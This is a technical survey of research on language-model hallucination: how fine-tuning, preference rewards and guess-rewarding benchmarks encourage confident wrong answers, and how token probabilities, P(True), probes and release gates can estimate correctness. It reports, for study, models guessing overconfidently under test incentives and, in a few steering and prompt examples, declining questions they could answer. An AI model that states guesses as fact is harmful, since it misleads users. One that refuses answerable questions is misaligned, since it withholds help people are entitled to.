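This shows that fine-tuning can damage existing knowledge, which is different from teaching a habit of guessing. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tried to separate the two. They repeated the experiment on newer models, and accuracy on familiar facts again fell, by about 15 percentage points. They then taught a model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others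 random codes. If the model were learning to answer regardless of what it knew, both kinds should do similar harm. A million facts with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while facts with random codes lowered it by 0 to 4 points, whatever their number. The researchers conclude that a new fact mainly interferes with stored facts about similar things, so learning about Bergadena disturbs what the model knows about Milan. Training the model to keep its outputs close to those of an earlier copy reduced the loss in the original experiment from about 15 points to 2.

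These experiments counted wrong answers to questions the model used to get right. They did not measure whether the model became more willing to answer questions it had never been able to answer, and the older suspicion has better support on that point. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which fine-tuned models responded to unfamiliar questions by imitating the replies they had learned for unfamiliar training examples. If those replies were confident statements of fact, the model would make up an answer and state it as fact.

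In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) took 3,468 conversations written by volunteers and edited the replies to remove claims that the base model, Qwen 3 4B, could not recall consistently. They then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people.

| Training data | Biographies declined | Claims supported by evidence | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
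| Original replies | 4 | 5,061 | 36% |
| Replies without unknown claims | 252 | 2,561 | 56% |

When trained on the original replies, the model wrote a biography of almost everybody, and nearly two thirds of its claims lacked support. When the unknown claims were removed from those replies, it declined about half the time, but it also made about half as many supported claims. The model may have learned to decline partly by example, because the rewriting step could replace a reply with a refusal if too little of it was left. But Becker and colleagues also report that hallucination changed when they varied only the share of known claims in the training data.

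### Rewards for replies that people prefer

After fine-tuning, developers commonly ask judges which of several replies is best, then use reinforcement learning to make the model produce more replies like the preferred ones. A judge who cannot check a person's birthday may well prefer a definite date to an admission of ignorance. A model rewarded for such answers would learn to sound certain whether or not it is likely to be right.

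The evidence for this step is less direct than for fine-tuning. OpenAI's preprint reprints two charts of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers matched how often they were right, but afterwards they matched less well. One would expect this if training rewarded confidence. However, the charts cover the probabilities of the letters A to D, and do not show how confidently GPT-4 worded its replies or what the judges liked. According to the same preprint, training on human preferences reduced other falsehoods, including common misconceptions.

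Some losses of calibration are harmless. The δ in Theorem 1 compares what a model generates with what its training source produces. An assistant that says "I don't know" whenever it is unsure will have a large δ, because the phrase is much rarer in ordinary text. It can still state accurate probabilities when asked how confident it is. The charts are worrying because they concern this second kind of calibration, which a system needs when it decides whether to answer.

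### Tests that reward a guess

Most tests of language models mark an answer right or wrong and give "I don't know" the same zero as an error. Guessing on such a test always has a higher expected score than declining, because at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right. A model that guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays will get about three right and 997 wrong, and will score higher than a model that declined all 1,000. If each error lost one point (L = 1), the same guesses would score about −995.

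Search does not remove this incentive. As OpenAI's preprint notes, a system that searches and finds nothing useful still does better by guessing.

To find out how common such marking is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten tests from four well-known leaderboards, most of which they consulted in June 2025. The tests cover science questions, mathematics, reasoning, programming and following instructions. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". These nine include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams; SWE-bench, in which a model must fix faults in software; and Humanity's Last Exam, which also reports calibration error but uses accuracy as its main score.

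The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a 10-point scale. Even there, a guess may score higher than "I don't know". The instructions assign 3 or 4 points to replies that do not help the user in a meaningful way, which could include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to fair replies with some problems. They list hallucinations among the possible problems. Automatic graders can also mistake a wrong answer for a right one, which gives guessing a further advantage.

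Ten tests are a small sample, and one of the leaderboards had already stopped adding results. Another is based on HELM, a large collection that includes some tests in which "I don't know" is the correct answer. In one, the model is asked which of two people planted a bomb and is told only their religions. But developers quote the tests on the main leaderboards when they announce models, and several of the ten appear in OpenAI's and Google's reports.

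A comparison of two OpenAI models shows what accuracy alone can hide. Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini on SimpleQA, first with just the questions, then with an added instruction that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when answering | Points per 100 questions at L = 1 |
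|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 22% | −54.9 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 20% | −59.1 |

On the plain questions, o4-mini gives more correct answers and would rank first on an ordinary leaderboard, but it also gives almost four times as many wrong answers. Its lead disappears when both models guess, so the lead does not reflect greater knowledge. An earlier OpenAI comparison, using results from the company's report on GPT-5, shows a similar pattern. GPT-5-mini was right on 22 percent of questions and wrong on 26 percent, while o4-mini was right on 24 percent and wrong on 75 percent.

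The third row also shows roughly how well GPT-5-mini would have answered the questions it declined. Telling it to guess added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 of wrong ones, so only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right. Most of its abstentions were therefore justified. Without that instruction, it still answered too often for a penalty of 1, since fewer than half of its answers were right and its score was below 0.

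### Objections to the incentive explanation

The survey shows that popular tests reward guessing, but it does not show that this is why models guess. To establish that, developers would have to train similar models towards different scoring rules and compare them. OpenAI's article says that tests do not directly cause hallucinations. Instead, OpenAI claims that developers keep whatever raises the score, and so tend to discard methods that make a model more cautious. Kalai and colleagues found that caution can lower accuracy: when they had four models withhold inconsistent answers, both errors and accuracy fell. However, GPT-5-mini shows that a company can release a cautious model while accuracy still dominates the leaderboards.

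Users may encourage guessing more than leaderboards do. Someone who gets "I don't know" in reply to half their questions may switch to a chatbot that always answers, especially if they can't tell which answers are false. SimpleQA probably exaggerates the problem, because its questions cover details as obscure as the years in which the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. A confidence threshold that varied with the stakes would let a chatbot guess freely about trivia, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely say how sure they want it to be. The developer therefore has to choose the threshold, and could still choose whichever one keeps customers even if the scoring rules changed.

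Caution can also require more computation. The method that Kalai and colleagues tested has the model answer twice and compare the answers, so each question takes three steps instead of one. OpenAI replies that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy, and gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can easily decline a question in Māori. That case is easy because the model knows nothing about the subject. A model that knows some Māori, as OpenAI acknowledges, has to work out how confident it should be. Calibration alone can take little computation, as with the model that gives every answer 50 percent confidence, but to abstain usefully a model must also distinguish the answers that are likely to be right from those that are likely to be wrong.

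Models still guess even though tests that penalise errors have existed for years. The preprint attributes this to such tests being too few and having too little influence. It cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which found that tests of hallucination had not caught on widely among researchers. It also argues that in most tests with penalties, the model is not told what the penalty is, whereas candidates in exams such as India's JEE know in advance how many marks they lose for a wrong answer. It therefore proposes adding stated penalties to the tests that developers already care about.

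Stating the penalty in the question may not be enough, since the four frontier models that scored below 0 on SimpleQA at L = 3 were all given the scoring rule. The penalty would also have to change how developers train models.

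## Estimating whether an answer is correct

A model that has the scoring rule in its prompt must still estimate how likely its draft is to be right. Some methods base this estimate on the model's output, such as the probabilities of its tokens or the answers it gives when asked the same question again. Others use its activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing each token. Reading activations requires access to the model's weights, which the companies behind most leading chatbots do not share.

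### Token probability

The signal that takes the least computation is the probability the model gives each token as it generates the answer. Software combines these probabilities into one score. For example, if an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, multiplying them gives 0.36, the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean (0.71 here) or the lowest value (0.5) instead. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) also uses the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens at each step, and the entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

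All these scores measure confidence in a particular wording. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) points out that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer to a question about the first president. A model splits probability between the two phrasings, so it can be confident of the fact and still give each phrasing a low score.

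Scoring only the tokens that carry the answer helps in estimating whether it is correct. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, give the example of "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". When they used the lowest token score to separate right from wrong trivia answers by Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the AUROC was 0.63 over the whole reply and 0.75 over the answer tokens alone.

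Some companies do not supply token probabilities, so *I-CALM* could not use this signal for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model judge its own answers. They put the question and the proposed answer in a new prompt, followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to the "True" option. Computing it requires one extra run of the model, which generates a single token. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, presents the options in both orders and averages the results to offset any bias toward one letter. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses a variant that asks the model many times and counts how often it replies "True".

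The models in the 2022 study had up to 52 billion weights, and most had no post-training. Without worked examples in the prompt, they typically gave a P(True) close to 50 percent. Adding twenty worked examples made the values reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers also helped, mainly on short questions.

Some recent models fail in the opposite direction. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) tested long answers to scientific questions and found that many models gave almost every answer a P(True) near 1, with no meaningful relation to whether the answer was right. The study attributes this to token probabilities collapsing towards the extremes, which affects P(True) because it is itself a token probability.

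P(IK), short for "the probability that I know", is an estimate the model makes before it answers. Kadavath and colleagues added a small extra output to the model and trained it to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly. They had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 of the answers were right, the training target for that question was two thirds. After training, a single pass over the question gives the estimate, so a system can decline without generating an answer.

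On new questions from TriviaQA, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", P(IK) was 18 percent. Placing a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78 percent. P(IK) did much worse on kinds of task it had not been trained on. After training on trivia alone, its AUROC was 0.606 on LAMBADA, in which a model must supply the last word of a passage. Adding LAMBADA and two other tasks to the training raised this to 0.853.

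A high P(IK) does not always reflect knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". About three quarters of those numbers are composite, so a model that picked a number from that range at random would seem to know the answer with 75 percent probability.

### Confidence in words or numbers

The most direct method is to ask the model how confident it is. A typical prompt, included in *BaseCal* (2026), gives the model the question and its best guess and asks for the probability, between 0.0 and 1.0, that the guess is correct. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) instead had models choose among ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a range of ten percentage points. Either method uses a few tokens and works with any chatbot.

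A model generates its stated confidence in the same way as the rest of its text, so the number need not match the token probabilities. In the four models that Kumaran and colleagues analysed, the correlation between stated confidence and token probabilities was only about 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence also tends to be too high, although developers can train models to state more accurate numbers.

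A model's stated confidence can still help separate right answers from wrong ones. *I-CALM* tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. When the model answered 97 percent of the questions, 53 percent of its answers were wrong. Releasing only the 56 percent of answers with the highest stated confidence reduced the share of wrong answers to 32 percent. This withheld 66 percent of the wrong answers and kept 82 percent of the right ones. The confidence values were less reliable as probabilities, with an expected calibration error of 0.17.

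### Agreement and semantic entropy

A system can also answer the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. The simplest score is the share of samples that match the draft answer. Ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one answer, plus the work of deciding which answers match.

That decision is harder than it looks, since "the Boardwalk" and "a Manchester club called the Boardwalk" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measure uncertainty over meanings. Their method samples several answers and uses a language model to group those that imply each other. It then computes the entropy of the groups:

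semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. (A fuller version weights the answers by their token probabilities instead of counting them equally.)

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers to the question of where Oasis played its first gig, and they fall into three meanings.

| Meaning | Answers | p | −p × ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Boardwalk, Manchester | 6 | 0.6 | 0.306 |
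| The Haçienda, Manchester | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| King Tut's, Glasgow | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| **Semantic entropy** | | | **0.898** |

If all ten answers had the same meaning, the entropy would be 0. If all ten had different meanings, it would be ln 10, or 2.30. A program that compared only the wording would also compute 2.30 for the answers in the table, greatly overstating the model's uncertainty.

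Semantic entropy gives one score per question, so all ten answers get 0.898, whether they name the Boardwalk or King Tut's. Agreement scores each answer separately, giving the Boardwalk 60 percent and King Tut's 10 percent, so it is more useful for judging a particular draft. A system also has to convert entropy into a probability, for example by fitting a curve to past questions with known answers.

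Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that it consistently detected errors better than token-level confidence did. Both agreement and semantic entropy assume that a question has one right answer. A model asked to name any composite number may give ten different correct answers and be scored as completely uncertain.

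### Probes that read activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. A probe is a small classifier that takes one of these lists, h, and computes the probability that the answer is right. The usual kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

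Fitting the weights w and the constant b requires a set of the model's answers marked right or wrong. After that, the probe takes almost no compute to run.

Orgad and colleagues found that how well a probe predicts whether an answer is correct depends heavily on which token it reads. On Mistral's trivia answers, a probe that read the last token of the reply had an AUROC of 0.71, while one that read the last token of the answer itself had 0.85. The best token-probability score had an AUROC of 0.75, and P(True) had 0.74.

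Answers marked correct or incorrect are essential for training probes to estimate whether an answer is correct. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared probes with measures that need no marked answers, such as the overall size of the activations. The probes had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89 on three models, while none of the other measures exceeded 0.62.

Probes also transfer poorly. Orgad and colleagues trained them on one of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance, but they rarely did better than token probability, which needs no training. But they transferred between similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They averaged the difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers over fifty questions to get a direction pointing towards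 "correct". In two of the three small models they compared, the directions for science questions, biology questions and common misconceptions were almost at right angles to one another, so a score along one does little to predict scores along the others.

That study scored answers that the researchers supplied. The direction had an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for token probability. The paper is now listed as *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so the researchers seem to have changed their view of how much activations add.

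### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A probe can predict errors without showing how the model uses that information. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the signal that makes a model decline to answer. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities, and classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a small number of simpler components called features.

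One feature was active almost exclusively on known names and another on unknown ones, across all four categories. The unknown-name feature responded to "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and "Turquoise Submarine", an invented Beatles song. When the researchers artificially increased this feature's activation, the smaller Gemma model declined nearly all of 100 questions and refused to answer about a well-known player. Increasing the known-name feature's activation made the model answer instead of declining, and it invented facts about Wilson Brown.

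Later parts of the model normally retrieve facts by attending to the name, and the researchers found that the unknown-name feature reduces that attention. They had found both features in the base model, before any chat training, so post-training seems to have taught the model to decline by using a signal from pretraining.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, reports a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when the model is asked a question. Features for familiar names suppress this group, and the model answers. The circuit misfires when the model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write.

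The circuit can also make a model decline a question it can answer. In an example on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread from August 2025, a prompt that cast the model as a preschool student increased the activity of an "I don't know" feature. The model then declined to work out the square root of 27, which it simplified correctly without that prompt.

Recognising a name is only part of estimating whether an answer is right. Ferrando and colleagues found a different feature that was more active just before wrong answers than before right ones. It responds to phrases such as "remains under investigation" in ordinary text. When used to detect wrong answers in an earlier Gemma model, it had an AUROC of 0.732.

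### Whether confidence causes abstention

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models use their confidence to decide whether to decline. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability each model gave to its chosen option. Then they asked the questions again with a fifth option, for declining. They also warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer, though every question had one.

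GPT-4o declined 57 percent of the questions. When its first-round confidence was 10 percentage points higher, it was about 12 points less likely to decline. Confidence predicted its decisions far better than the question's difficulty or subject did. In all four models, stated confidence contributed separately to the decision to decline, even though it was worse than token probability at telling right answers from wrong ones.

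To test for a causal effect, the researchers changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They picked 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to declining and 25 on which the preference was weak, and calculated the average difference in activations between the two groups. Subtracting this difference while the model processed new questions raised abstention from 28.2 percent to 66.5 percent, and adding it lowered abstention to 7.0 percent. The researchers attributed about two thirds of the effect to a shift in confidence towards the real answers, and about a quarter to a change in how readily the model declined at a given level of confidence.

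The experiment clearly shows that something in the activations controls abstention, but it is less clear that this is an estimate of whether the answer is correct. The researchers chose the 50 questions by comparing the model's preference for answering with its preference for declining, so the difference may partly represent willingness to decline. Their confidence measure also includes the probability of the fifth option, which is close to the behaviour the measure is supposed to explain.

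The accuracy figures support the same conclusion. At the most cautious setting, Gemma answered 33.5 percent of the questions and got 59 percent of those right. At the least cautious setting, it answered 93 percent and got 54 percent of those right. The additional answers were therefore right about 51 percent of the time, only slightly less often than the answers given at the most cautious setting.

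GPT-4o did not make full use of its confidence either. It got 64 percent right when it had to answer every question and 69 percent right on the questions it answered when it could decline. Yet its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90 on similar questions. If that figure held here, keeping the same number of answers but selecting those with the highest token probabilities would have raised accuracy to at least 81 percent.

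### Comparing the signals

In 2024, probes appeared to have a clear advantage over token probability, but more recent results are mixed. The table also includes *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study in which models had to write correct programs.

| Study | Model and task | AUROC, token probabilities | AUROC, activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues (2024) | Mistral-7B-Instruct, trivia | 0.75 | 0.85 |
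| Armstrong and colleagues (2026) | Small open models, supplied answers | 0.578 | 0.693 |
| Kumaran and colleagues (2026) | Gemma 3 27B, multiple-choice facts | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) | Qwen2.5-Coder, programming | 0.703 | 0.677 |
| *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) | DiffuCoder, programming | 0.838 | 0.842 |

The tasks differ between rows, so AUROCs can be compared fairly only within a row. Even for a single type of signal, AUROC ranges from barely better than chance to over 0.8. The probe in the Gemma study was also at a disadvantage because it read the activations before the model had committed to an answer.

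Studies also disagree about how stated confidence compares with other methods. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists an earlier study that found stated confidence better calibrated than token probability, another that found token probability better for less common questions, and a third that found agreement better than stated confidence. The paper shows that the best-performing method can change with how researchers take the measurements, even when the answers are the same.

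Calibration depends heavily on whether the raw scores have been corrected. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports raw calibration errors of 0.130 for agreement, 0.125 and 0.141 for two probes, and 0.629 for entropy. Entropy's error is so high mainly because entropy is not a probability. After the researchers fitted a curve that converts each score into a probability, the probes' errors fell to 0.039 and 0.072, and most of the signals that use only outputs had even lower errors.

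Post-training tends to make raw scores too extreme. Kadavath and colleagues found that their chat models looked badly calibrated, but that temperature scaling with a single constant, 2.5, largely fixed this on three different tests. Temperature scaling divides the model's internal scores for the options by a constant before converting them into probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues needed a constant of 4.1 for GPT-4o, which would turn a probability of 99 percent into about 75 percent if there were two options. After that correction, the calibration error was only 0.046.

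Moon measured the effect at different stages of training, using four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Training on human or automated preferences increased overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by 9.3 percentage points compared with fine-tuning on example replies. The four families share some of their training methods and data, so the result may not hold for other models. It is consistent with the loss of calibration in OpenAI's charts for GPT-4.

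The token probability of the final answer is also harder to interpret for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. If the reasoning ends with "so it was the Haçienda", the model will probably repeat that name with near certainty, whether or not it is right. The probability then mostly measures how reliably the model copies its own conclusion.

Even without that problem, the signals from such models can be poor. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its larger R1. On multiple-choice science questions, the average token probability had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.427, and P(True) had 0.360 or 0.370, depending on the prompt. Giving every answer a confidence of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. These are raw scores for one small model, and recalibration might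 improve them considerably.

Reasoning also provides some evidence of whether an answer is correct. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), solutions were wrong more often when they were long or when the model assigned low probabilities to their tokens. Both signals take almost no extra computation to obtain, so a probe is worth building only if it improves on them.

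### Mistakes that a model repeats

Suppose the model in the Oasis example had named the Haçienda ten times out of ten. Agreement would be 100 percent and semantic entropy 0, just as if it had named the Boardwalk every time. Farquhar acknowledged this limit when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the work: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." Drawing more samples would not help, because the model would repeat the same mistake.

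The other output signals are likely to fail on the same questions. When ten samples are identical, the model usually gives that answer a high token probability. P(True) and stated confidence come from the same weights that produced the mistake. If those weights associate Oasis with the Haçienda, the model will probably judge the answer correct when asked to check it. Combining these signals therefore gives less protection than it seems to.

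Probes have a better chance because they are trained on answers marked right or wrong, which provide an outside source of truth. Orgad and colleagues sorted trivia questions by how the model behaved over 30 attempts, and trained probes to recognise each pattern from a single answer. The probes achieved AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 in recognising questions that produced many different answers. They also had difficulty with repeated mistakes, achieving only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time.

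In another experiment, the researchers had a probe choose the best of the 30 attempts. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions, including ones that the model usually got wrong but had answered correctly at least once. The activations for those questions evidently contained information that the model's usual answer did not reflect. The method cannot recover a right answer that never appears among the attempts.

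### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty

A model could predict its own errors fairly well just by recognising that questions about obscure people are hard. Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate this from knowledge of the model's own abilities. They took two models of the same size that had learned from different text and trained each to estimate P(IK) from its own trivia results. Then they looked at the questions that only one model got right.

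| Questions | A's average P(IK) | B's average P(IK) |
|---|---|---|
| Only A was right (650) | 46.3% | 40.9% |
| Only B was right (826) | 40.8% | 47.7% |

Each model's average P(IK) was about 6 percentage points higher on the questions it got right. If P(IK) reflected only difficulty, the average should not depend on which model had been right, so the gap is evidence of some self-knowledge, but not much, since each model's average was below 50 percent even on questions it had answered correctly.

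In a second test, the researchers trained both models to predict A's results, and each reached an AUROC of 0.863. B was better than A at predicting B's results, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. Another model can therefore learn most of what P(IK) captures from the record of right and wrong answers.

The same doubt applies to probes. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that the length of the reasoning, the form of the answer and the difficulty of the problem all predict success, so a probe can score well by detecting only these features. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found that, after controlling for difficulty, activations from early in the reasoning added little when comparing different questions. They could still help to tell a right answer from a wrong one when the model had attempted the same question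 twice. Difficulty cannot explain that result, because it is the same for both attempts.

For many uses, estimating a question's difficulty is enough, because a system that declines the hardest questions will make fewer errors. But such a system will do badly on easy questions that its model gets wrong, such as those about a well-known fact missing from its training text. It also has no basis for choosing between two draft answers to the same question, such as the Boardwalk and the Haçienda, because the difficulty estimate is the same for both.

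## Gates that decide whether an answer is released

GPT-4o made poor use of its token probabilities when deciding whether to decline. A gate applies a confidence signal directly. The model is told not to decline and drafts an answer to every question. The gate scores the draft, for example with P(True). A formula fitted beforehand to questions with known answers converts this score into a probability that the draft is right. The gate releases the draft only if this probability is above the confidence threshold, t.

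### Turning scores into probabilities

Logistic recalibration is the usual way to convert a score into a probability, and Terven and colleagues use it with P(True). They start from the model's logits, the raw numbers that it converts into token probabilities, and subtract the logit for "False" from the logit for "True" to get z. The recalibrated probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

The constants a and b are chosen to make the observed "right" and "wrong" labels in a labelled set of answers most probable. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 leaves the raw score unchanged. Suppose z is 2.2, so the raw P(True) is 0.90. If the labelled questions give a = 0.5 and b = −0.3, the recalibrated probability is 0.69, and a gate with a threshold of 0.75 withholds a draft it would have released on the raw score. Temperature scaling is the same formula with b fixed at 0.

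Isotonic recalibration assumes only that the probability of being right never falls as the score rises. Suppose eight labelled drafts, from the lowest score to the highest, are wrong, wrong, right, wrong, right, right, wrong and right. The method starts with probabilities of 0 for the wrong drafts and 1 for the right ones. Wherever the probability falls as the score rises, it merges the neighbouring drafts and gives them their average. The result is 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 and 1. Isotonic recalibration can follow any rising curve, whereas the logistic formula always has the same S shape. But it needs more labels, because a probability can rest on very few answers, as the 1 here rests on a single draft. It also creates ties, and the gate can't separate drafts that share a value.

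Learning a better score can improve the risk-coverage curve by ranking answers more accurately. Calibrating the score and setting the threshold only determine where on that curve the gate operates.

### Training the gate or training the model

Terven and colleagues compared a learned gate with reinforcement learning on the same model, Qwen3-14B. To build the gate, they had the model write four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and marked all 8,000 against the answer key. They then trained a small set of additional weights to predict "True" or "False" from the question and the answer, and recalibrated the gate on 500 other questions. The gate scores new answers without using the answer key.

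In the reinforcement-learning runs, the prompt stated a threshold t and the model either answered or replied "IDK". The reward for each reply was its utility, in which every answer costs a stake of t. Each training question came up three times, with eight sampled replies each time, and the method reinforced replies that scored above the average of the others in their group. The four versions, or arms, differed as follows:

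- **A** compared replies in two groups of four and kept the same threshold each time a question came up.
- **B** compared all eight replies together, again with one threshold per question.
- **C** compared all eight and showed each question with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90.
- **D** used the same prompts as C but always calculated the reward with t = 0.75.

The researchers trained each arm and the selector three times with different random seeds. They tested them all on 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and 500 from NQ-Open, at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which the reinforcement-learning runs had not used. The table averages utility and coverage over both thresholds and pools the errors.

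| System | TriviaQA utility | Coverage | Selective risk | NQ-Open utility | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, threshold in prompt | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Arm A | −0.009 | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.038 | 12.8% | 55.6% |
| Arm B | −0.001 | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.036 | 12.5% | 54.1% |
| Arm C | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
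| Arm D | −0.027 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.077 | 23.4% | 58.5% |
| Gate with recalibrated P(True) | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Gate with learned selector | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0 | 0% | undefined |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the P(True) gate and made fewer errors among its answers. Almost all the extra coverage comes from the 0.85 threshold, where the P(True) gate released only two answers. The 0.65 threshold is a fairer test of ranking because both gates released about 40 percent of the drafts. At that threshold, selective risk was 16.2 percent for the selector and 23.0 percent for the P(True) gate. The selector's AUROC was 0.852, against 0.779 for P(True).

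The additional labels helped only when Terven and colleagues used them to train a scorer that could take account of the question and answer themselves. When they used the same 8,000 labels to refit the logistic formula for P(True), utility stayed at 0.024.

The differences between the reinforcement-learning arms were inconsistent. C beat D by 0.051 and 0.075 with two seeds and lost by 0.019 with the third. All three planned comparisons (B with A, C with B, and C with D) had 99 percent intervals that included zero. A weakness in the reward may contribute. If all eight replies in a group are answers, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average cancels the change. The model then learns nothing from that group about the penalty for an error. Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered C's coverage by only 2.0 percentage points and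 D's by 2.2, while the selector's fell from about 41 to 21 percent.

This does not show that gates beat reinforcement learning in general. Each arm trained on 504 questions and the selector on 2,000, and other researchers have had better results with different rewards and training methods. Zhang and colleagues compared one such method, TruthRL, with gates that released the same share of answers. They measured how much of the reduction in risk came from answering more questions correctly and how much came from withholding wrong answers rather than right ones. Averaged over three models and three datasets, the original model got 84.3 percent of the questions that TruthRL declined wrong. A gate using semantic entropy did just as well, at 84.6 percent. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly.

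A developer can therefore train the model for accuracy alone and add a gate afterwards. Zhang and colleagues did this with a probe, and their selective risk averaged 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage. Their method did better in 17 of 27 comparisons, which is a modest lead, but the operator can still change the gate's threshold.

### Conformal abstention

Conformal abstention limits errors even when the score is a poor estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. It uses labelled questions to set a cutoff on the raw score. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues developed it for language models in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024). Their score is the number of additional samples that the model itself judges to agree with the draft answer.

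The operator chooses an error target, α, and collects n labelled questions, called the calibration set. For each possible cutoff, the method counts the wrong answers that the gate would have released. It then picks the lowest cutoff for which

(wrong answers released + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Suppose there are 19 calibration questions, each with a draft and five additional samples, and the target is 10 percent.

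| Samples that must agree | Released | Wrong | (Wrong + 1) / 20 | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 7 | 40% | 37% |
| 1 | 17 | 5 | 30% | 29% |
| 2 | 14 | 4 | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 11 | 2 | 15% | 18% |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 10% | 20% |

The lowest cutoff that meets the target is 4, so the gate releases a draft when at least four of the five samples agree with it.

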